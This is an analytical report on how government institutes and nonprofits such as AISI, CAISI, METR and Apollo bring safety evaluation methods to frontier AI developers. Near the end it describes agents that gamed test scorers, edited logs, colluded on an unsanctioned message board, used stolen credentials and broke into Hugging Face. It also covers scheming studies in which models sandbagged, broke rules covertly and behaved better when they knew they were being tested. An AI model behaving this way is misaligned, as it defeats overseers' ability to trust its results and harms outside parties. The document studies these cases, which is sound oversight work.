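The users that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention are other national institutes and evaluators, including nonprofits and some in the United States. They mention frontier companies only as possible future users. The AI Security Institute says it wrote the Playbook for "anyone building evaluation capability", from a researcher running a first test to an organisation starting from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic already had large evaluation teams, and presumably their own software, when Inspect came out, and replacing that software would be a lot of trouble for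 a modest gain.

A developer does have one good reason to use Inspect, which is to reproduce someone else's result. When AISI reports that a model attacked software in a simulation, the developer's engineers can investigate much faster if they can run the same test with the same settings. If they did this without adopting Inspect for their own work, the degree of uptake would be "tried". Routine use would matter more, because a developer that ran its own tests in Inspect could try an outsider's new test with little effort.

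A shared tool also spreads its designers' mistakes. In 2026 AISI reported that the usual limits on how much computing an agent may use in a test can distort the result, because raising the limit changes how capable the agent looks. If many evaluators copied the same limit, they would all underestimate the same model, and their matching results would seem to confirm one another. AISI has since released optstop, a free tool that gives more computing to the tests whose results are least certain.

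### The Alignment Project and other grants

Grants fund methods that have yet to be developed. AISI's first large scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 to researchers in universities, industry and civil society, who could apply for up to £200,000 each. AISI announced 20 winners in April 2025, so the awards total at most £4 million. Systemic safety is mostly about how society copes with AI already in use, so much of the research may be more useful to hospitals or banks than to developers.

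The Alignment Project is much larger, and its subject is closer to what developers need. On 19 February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If those projects received all of it, they would average £450,000 each, enough to pay a small team for a year or two.

Some of the partners are developers. Anthropic was a partner when AISI launched the project in 2025, and OpenAI joined in February 2026. This could help a grantee a lot, because a company that has put money into a project has some reason to read the results, and its staff may talk to the researchers before they publish. The Leeds student, who knew no one at Anthropic, could gain a contact there this way.

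Developers are likely to favour research they can use over research that embarrasses them. Even if AISI makes all the decisions, applicants can read the list of partners and choose topics those partners would like. A student whose method shows that a partner's monitoring is easy to evade might worry that the finding will hurt her next application. AISI could reduce this worry by keeping partners out of project selection and guaranteeing that grantees can publish whatever they find.

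The partners also make it harder to say what AISI contributes. OpenAI and Anthropic are rich enough to fund 60 alignment projects alone, so AISI's contribution would have to be something else, such as finding researchers the companies do not know, giving applicants confidence that the money is independent, or getting competitors to pay for work that benefits all of them. The last is probably the most valuable, because a company has little reason to pay for a method that its rivals can use for free unless the rivals are paying too.

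It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's results. AISI's updates from February to late October 2026 cover a lot of its own research but announce no findings from the project. That is not surprising after eight months, since a university group may need several months to hire someone. No developer is known to have adopted a method from the project, and AISI should expect people to start asking about this in 2027.

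AISI had been funding research for two years when Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised against it, but their concern about its technical staff still applies. Someone at AISI has to understand the papers from sixty projects well enough to tell which ones a developer should hear about. If nobody has time for that, the grants will still support good research, but the methods will reach companies only through the usual academic routes.

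### DualChem

DualChem, the October 2026 chemistry benchmark, is an example of a company supplying a method to the government. Scale AI, which builds testing systems for public and private customers, made it with CAISI under a February 2025 research agreement. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, told FedScoop that Scale suggested the partnership and the government chose chemistry.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as the design and synthesis of molecules. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous, since the same procedure might help somebody make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale wanted to learn how models handle such questions and how much the answers could help a novice.

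Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds. Their ratings of a question's seriousness often differed from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

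This last result is the most useful one for developers because it helps them decide what to train. A model that fails to recognize a dangerous question needs to learn more chemistry, while one that recognizes the danger and answers anyway needs to learn to act on it. DualChem suggests that many models recognize the danger and still answer, a problem that a test of only obviously harmful requests could easily miss.

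Fenkell said that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones, so Scale kept the questions away from the models. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but a developer that cannot see the questions has to rely on Scale or CAISI to run the benchmark. Scale tested the 30 models itself, so they do not count as 30 cases of uptake. No developer is known to have changed a model because of the results.

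The project also took about 20 months to get from the agreement to its first benchmark, which covers one field. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build more tests in any field the government cared about. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but CAISI would have struggled to make many such tests with its small budget and shrinking staff.

### Written guidance

AISI's February 2025 paper on principles for evaluating misuse safeguards was fairly general. It recommended that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all this is enough. The example safety case AISI published three months later was more helpful because a company could copy its structure and substitute its own evidence.

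AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards that same May. OpenAI's staff probably learned more about what the principles meant by seeing their filters fail than they could have from the paper, which was all that developers without an AISI agreement had.

On 12 October 2026 AISI published a broader paper on technical best practice for frontier AI development. It set out which practices AISI thinks developers need most urgently and how AISI would work with industry and others to develop them. According to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, the guidance addresses gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. Many of the practices still had to be developed, so the paper is closer to a work plan than a set of instructions, and it is too recent to have changed much.

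Four days later CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents" when organisations train or evaluate powerful agents. The agencies use the term for cases where agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's limits or security measures, The Vanguard USA reports.

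In a control incident, the agent itself departs from its task. The definition excludes cases where an attacker hijacks the agent with a planted email or has given the model a backdoor, because the agencies treat the agent's actions in those cases as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies also want organisations to report near-misses, which they define as events that could reasonably have become incidents.

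The practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. An organisation should give agents only the access they need and plan for them to find any mistake in the controls. It should decide in advance who can shut an agent down and when. After an incident, it should keep the evidence, check that its controls work before restarting anything, and tell the authorities and the public what happened.

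OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September cover much of the same ground.

| Subject | OpenAI, 28 September | US agencies, 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or resuming a run | Senior leaders review the safety case, and any of them can veto the run | Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk |
| Containment | Secure the sandbox and the systems around it, and keep attacking them to find gaps | Limit access to what the task needs, allow only approved network connections, and test the controls before use |
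| Monitoring | Watch agents live, and pause the run if nobody answers an urgent alert | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Investigation | Keep records that nobody can alter, and look for the cause in training | Preserve the model and its environment for investigators |
| Outside checks | Give auditors enough access to verify the safety case | Have independent auditors assess controls and monitoring |
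| Disclosure | Publish findings after the investigation, and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible | Report to CAISI and the NSA voluntarily, and tell the public as early as feasible |

OpenAI and the agencies probably reached the same practices separately. OpenAI published first, and it says that it cut its research systems off from the internet after the Hugging Face incident. The agencies' work started before the summer's incidents. It grew out of a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI plan and a workshop that NIST held in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

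ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies drew on existing federal guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely. The agencies also received feedback from members of Task Group 8, the part of NIST's consortium that deals with what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. Published accounts do not name the members who commented. If they came from developers, the document may mainly pass the leading companies' practices on to everyone else. That would still help smaller companies learn how to contain an agent before one escapes.

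The practices also cover organisations that evaluate agents, so the institutes could use the advice themselves. AISI's July tests conflicted with what the guidance later advised on network access and monitoring, though AISI had fixed both problems before the guidance came out.

The accounts of the document don't mention any developer that has promised to follow it. The guidance could gain more force if a law or government contract refers to it. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The agencies' definitions would be an obvious starting point for deciding what counts as an incident.

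International standards are another possible route. The institutes' international network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. In September OpenAI proposed using the network to develop common technical standards for frontier AI, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). These would include shared measurements of how far AI is automating its own development, rules on when humans must step in, and procedures for reporting incidents.

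An outsider's method that made it into such a standard would reach the highest degree of uptake at several companies at once. But OpenAI does not want the standards to become a licensing system or a compulsory check before release, and would let each government decide whether to make them law. Until a government did so, a developer could help write a standard and then decline to follow it.

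## Access that companies and governments can withdraw

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it and the institute's own government keeps funding the work and lets staff share what they find. AISI also depends on a foreign government, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies and the US government can restrict what they send abroad. Any one of these parties can stop the testing without asking the others.

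### Early promises from developers

At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, several leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. They did not settle what they would supply or how early. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only big developer to have given AISI any pre-release access. By the end of that year, AISI had also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, without a new law requiring it.

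A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the meaning of "before release" can be unclear. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its safety documentation weeks later. According to Time magazine, Google gave AISI the model only after the launch. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit the year before, and Google replied that it was keeping them. A developer can reasonably regard an experimental version as part of its own testing, but a member of the public who finds a jailbreak can use it immediately. It is not publicly known what AISI told Google about the model, or whether Google changed anything as a result.

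### The June export controls

By spring 2026 AISI had unusually good access to new models. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's other new model, before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

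The Lords were debating the subject because of a US order issued four days earlier. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic under export control law to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting, attributes the order to a jailbreak that American officials had found. The ban covered even foreign employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic took its best models off the world market for several weeks. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

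It is not publicly clear what AISI could use during those weeks. AISI had Mythos 5 by 28 July, when its security staff stopped the cyber tests that had gone wrong. If the directive cut off AISI, one of the teams best able to find the next jailbreak lost access. American officials could answer that they wanted as few people as possible to have the model until Anthropic had dealt with the known jailbreak.

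The episode showed that US law can forbid Anthropic to share a model with AISI, while no British law can require Anthropic to share one. In August, the FT reported, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. About a week later the FT reported that AISI had not received the new model. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

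In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On that account, Anthropic had not singled out AISI. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also had no access to 5.1, although it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long talks, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

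Anthropic's reason for drawing the line there is less certain. The company declined to comment to the FT, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, reports that it gave AISI no explanation. At the launch, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. Some Whitehall officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but according to Minval Politika, nobody had confirmed this. Politico's reporting later in September makes the suspicion look more plausible, but it remains unconfirmed.

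By contrast, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch. De Zoete pointed to this in his letter, writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint reports. That is a fair defence, but it is also a retreat, because an institute that tests a range of models relies on the companies to say which ones are big jumps. Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields where AISI's work on safeguards has produced the most documented fixes.

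Commentators disagreed about how much one withheld model mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more models to be withheld because he thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He wrote that a British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". TNW set out the opposite case, that the decision might be a one-off, and said the test would be whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before launch.

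### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard, so the evidence is fairly strong. OpenAI declined to comment.

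A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with American partners. The official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The security argument has some force. If a model can break into well-defended networks, a government has good reason to find out which of its own networks are vulnerable before more people get the model, even friendly people. AISI's July tests, in which agents had acted against real targets on the open internet, would have been another reason for caution, though the official's reported remarks did not mention them.

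The claim that this was the policy for every new model is harder to assess. AISI had received Mythos, Fable and Astra before their public release, which is compatible with the official's claim if US agencies had reviewed those models first and then let the companies share them with AISI. In that case the request would have delayed AISI's access without blocking it. But a delay matters a great deal when a company plans to launch within weeks, because AISI needs time to find a flaw and the developer needs time to fix it.

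The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The next day Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech at Imperial College London that supported the Telegraph's account. He said Britain had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks included a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and Narayan said it helped secure the agreement.

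Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, and AISI may have gone without models for a shorter or longer time. The White House had made its request by 24 September, perhaps well before. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond the one Anthropic model, and Narayan's use of "retain" is consistent with that. Nobody has named a model other than Mythos 5.1 that AISI would have received in those weeks but did not.

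The evidence that access came back is also incomplete. Narayan named one model that AISI was evaluating, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may have been free to share Argon all along. Better evidence for OpenAI came a month later, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to the same parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company valued its work with AISI on the safety and security of its models and looked forward to continuing it (White, 2026). She did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any later model.

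When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but he did not claim to have a guarantee, and neither government has published one.

### What AISI missed, and what it could still do

The September dispute mainly threatened AISI's ability to get findings to developers in time. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but AISI misses the period in which the developer can change its safeguards before launch. AISI's 2025 work with Anthropic took place in that period, on early versions of the filters.

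Mythos 5.1 is an odd case, though, because Anthropic deliberately relaxed the model's safeguards and relied on restricting who could use it. AISI would probably have had fewer filters to break than on an ordinary product. It mostly lost knowledge of what the model could do, which British ministers and network defenders need more than Anthropic does. Anthropic also lost something if AISI would have spotted a weakness that Anthropic's American testers missed, but nobody outside can know that.

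AISI could keep studying the models it already had, because the White House request concerned new ones. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it published its simulations of supply-chain attacks by Astra. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked an open-source project during the July tests. Three days later it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models worked, but that further training could undo some of the protection.

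No company can block research like that last study, which used open models, but a developer still has to find out whether the method works on a closed model.

AISI can also test a closed model after release, as CAISI did when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI had early access to that product, and an institute without early access would take longer.

### Could Britain secure its access?

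Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in response to the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published later, on 18 November 2026, lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British law.

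A statute would help if a developer were unwilling to give AISI access. Britain could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model to British customers, and most companies would probably comply rather than leave the market. A statute would do much less if a foreign government were unwilling. If Washington issued another directive like the one in June, Anthropic could not obey both governments and would probably withhold the model from Britain, leaving both AISI and British companies without access to it.

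Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey proposed a different remedy in August 2026, before the dispute. They recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments. They also wanted the government to list the loss of frontier AI on its national risk registers, so that somebody has to plan for it. A guarantee between governments addresses the June problem better than a statute does. But an administration that can reverse a request within weeks can presumably reverse a guarantee too, unless breaking it would have consequences.

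More testing law might also strain relations with the companies that currently cooperate. According to the summary of *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), AISI "is treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Its staff get their most useful information, such as classifier scores and unpublished rules, from engineers who choose to share it. Legislators could easily require a company to supply a model, but they would find it hard to compel its engineers to hold helpful weekly meetings.

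The UK government has so far been the most dependable of the three parties. It has increased AISI's budget, and ministers lobbied Washington on the institute's behalf. Parliament has had more trouble with AISI. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026)). The delay did not affect any developer, but AISI may one day need those members to vote for its legal powers.

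### CAISI's public assessments stop

CAISI doesn't need a foreign government's permission to test American models, and its difficulties in 2026 came from its own government. In June, days after President Trump signed his executive order on testing frontier models, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The stated reason was that the administration was still putting the order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request about AISI as well.

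People in the administration told the Journal that some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over how the government evaluates models. Others were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo that the White House published the same week discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but not CAISI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that heavy testing by any agency would slow companies down.

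The stated reason would justify a short pause while the agencies divided up their responsibilities. But the White House finished its testing framework on 3 August, and the Associated Press still described the publication halt as in force in November, so the executive order was by then a weaker explanation for the halt than it had been in June.

The centre stopped publicly assessing particular models but continued other kinds of work, so the Associated Press's statement that it had stopped publishing its research was slightly too broad.

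| CAISI's work | Position from June to November 2026 | What reached companies without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Public assessments of named models | Halted | Nothing new |
| Testing models for the government | Continued internally, as of June | Nothing |
| Feedback to developers on their own models | Not publicly known | Nothing |
| Benchmarks built with partners | Scale published DualChem in October | The overall results, but not the questions |
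| Written guidance | Ten practices for control incidents, with the NSA and CISA, in October | The full text |

The work on agent hijacking shows the loss most clearly. When the US institute published that research in January 2025, any company could copy its improvements, such as repeating each attack many times. If CAISI made a similar improvement in the summer of 2026 while assessing a named model, OpenAI or Anthropic might have heard about it in private, but a company without an agreement would not have. The Journal reported that CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, but did not say whether developers were still getting results.

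Outsiders also lost a way to check whether developers act on CAISI's findings. They could once compare a weakness in a CAISI report with the fixes described in the developer's next system card, but now they have only the system card.

### Who directs CAISI

The centre's quick changes of director in 2026 may have affected developers' trust in it. Some officials thought the White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April because of its feud with Anthropic. If they were right, the administration's relations with one developer determined who would run the body that tests all of them.

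CAISI's chain of command began to change at the same time, months before the plan to transfer three of its senior officials to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him, according to a Commerce official cited in CNA's account of The Information's reporting. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

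Critics of the informal reporting line to the White House told the Associated Press that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed executive discretion, which overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He also said officials should explain their decisions in public, "and that's not happening".

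Closeness to the president may bring the centre prominence and money, which matter to a body so small and poorly funded. A developer's chief executive is also more likely to return a call from the White House than one from a small office in a measurement agency. But a company that has quarrelled with the president may be reluctant to give his staff a model without safeguards and a list of its weaknesses. Anthropic has the most obvious reason to hesitate, and it is one of the two developers that have worked most closely with the centre.

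Nobody has produced an example of a finding that the White House changed, but outsiders would struggle to find one because the assessments are unpublished. OpenAI seems to think CAISI is worth saving. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in June that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI has its own interest in this, since it would probably rather deal with testers it already knows than with unfamiliar intelligence agencies.

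### Executive Order 14409

The June order (14409) gives the central role to security agencies. It directs a small group of them to develop a classified measure of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The voluntary 30 days of government access apply to these models and come before their developers share them with "trusted partners", mostly firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

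Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises that last arrangement because, when the same official sets the standard and applies it, nobody with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake is in a position to do so. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards independently, since they already hold the necessary clearances and take no money from developers. She accepts that this extra assessment would take time and resources. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because none are public.

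The White House's 3 August announcement of the framework did not include the measures testers would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CNA reports that CAISI has a role in the framework but does not specify that role.

For outside research, classification matters more than the 30 days. Secrecy has advantages in a cyber test, since a published one can teach attackers. But if the agencies adopted the Leeds student's technique as part of the classified measure, she might never find out, and other researchers could not correct her mistakes. A company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning enough about the technique to use it on the next model.

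The framework may also change what companies are willing to show. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might rethink their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. A voluntary tester relies on developers to report problems early, and they have less reason to do so when the tester can affect the launch date. Companies also face pressure to disclose more. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. A week later, guidance from CAISI and the security agencies still described such reports as voluntary.

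## How nonprofits bring methods to developers

A few small nongovernmental research groups do much of the same work as AISI and CAISI. The best known are METR and Apollo Research, which both showed their work at the 2023 summit. Like the institutes, they need a developer's permission to see anything nonpublic, but they have no minister to lobby for them.

### Who pays for the work

METR began as the evaluations team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became an independent nonprofit in December 2023. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluating models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. For one investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR used free tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices.

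Apollo Research has looked for money in more places. AISI, one of the state institutes, was an early customer and contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception. In December 2024 Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit millions every year, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). Its website now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If developers buy it, Apollo will be assessing its own customers, a conflict of interest that METR avoids.

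In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the problem was partly, "as always," money. Groups that refuse developers' money have to keep persuading donors to fund them, but taking it means they have to convince everyone else that they are still independent.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known method measures how long a task an AI model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually manage the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a skilled person time *t*, the model's chance of completing it is roughly

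$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure appeals to developers because they can use one number to compare models released years apart. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included METR's estimate that the model's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. This counts as "acknowledged" on the five degrees of uptake, because METR ran the test and OpenAI only reported the result.

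METR promised in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its work would "feed directly into company risk management". That is plausible, since a company could decide that any model past a certain time horizon needs tighter security. But the measure gets harder to use as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the best model fails, and timing people on tasks that last for weeks is expensive.

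### Safety policies with thresholds

METR had more influence on developers' written policies. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies. A company would decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, test for those abilities, and, if a model had them, stop until the safeguards were good enough. For example, a company might say it will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until the model's filters withstand a serious attack.

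Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish their own. OpenAI applied this idea in September 2026 when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

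Several developers reached this highest degree of uptake. METR's contribution is clearest at Anthropic. OpenAI and Google wrote their policies later, and could have been copying Anthropic or responding to the British government, which had asked companies to publish their safety policies before the 2023 summit.

Companies can also weaken a policy after adopting it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to allow itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a threshold is supposed to bind a company even when stopping would hurt its business, as it would after a competitor's launch.

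### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 METR has also reviewed developers' arguments that their models are safe. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR thought this review was much closer to rigorous outside scrutiny than earlier arrangements, but warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them.

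In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI systems, by automating research, speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and said its own earlier research showed how hard it was to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

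According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

Anthropic has gone through this kind of review several times, so the practice is now routine there. It is harder to tell whether the reviews changed Anthropic's conclusions. The best sign that Anthropic takes the criticism seriously is that it gave METR more access five months after the May review.

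### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best public example of a nonprofit working inside a developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient.

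Greenblatt (2026) writes that they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Most or all of the agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent breaks into a program and retrieves a secret string called a flag. On 8 July, one agent decided that its task could not be solved legitimately and set up a message board on an internal server. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which allowed them to cheat on any task.

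The agents then worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating. Some swapped the target program for one that was easier to break, and others tried to edit the logs. Some ended their own runs early to send the others information about the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

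METR and Redwood took no payment, which made their account more credible than one from a paid contractor. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But OpenAI limited the questions they could ask. They could study how the agents behaved and reasoned, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, although the agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. Nor could they question the internal model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

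With so little time, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. One analysis agent described how another agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later said the analysis agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

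OpenAI used the findings in its own report on the incident, but METR did not see that report before publication. According to The Decoder, METR had also proposed that, as a general practice, companies log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI has now tried this once and set the terms itself.

### Apollo's study of covert behaviour

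Apollo specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo published a joint study of it in September 2025. Nobody can observe a secret aim directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In controlled tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 all behaved in ways consistent with scheming, according to AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*.

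The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away with deliberative alignment, a technique that OpenAI had already developed. It teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts, in this case rules against covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers tested the retrained models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 scenarios. For o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The tests were designed to elicit misbehaviour, so neither figure measures how often o3 would misbehave in ordinary use.

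The retrained models often noticed that they were being tested. The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this and more when they were not, and could not rule out that the training had partly taught the models to behave well in tests. Further red-teaming still found misbehaviour. The researchers also relied on reading the models' reasoning, a method that will stop working if models no longer reason in readable English.

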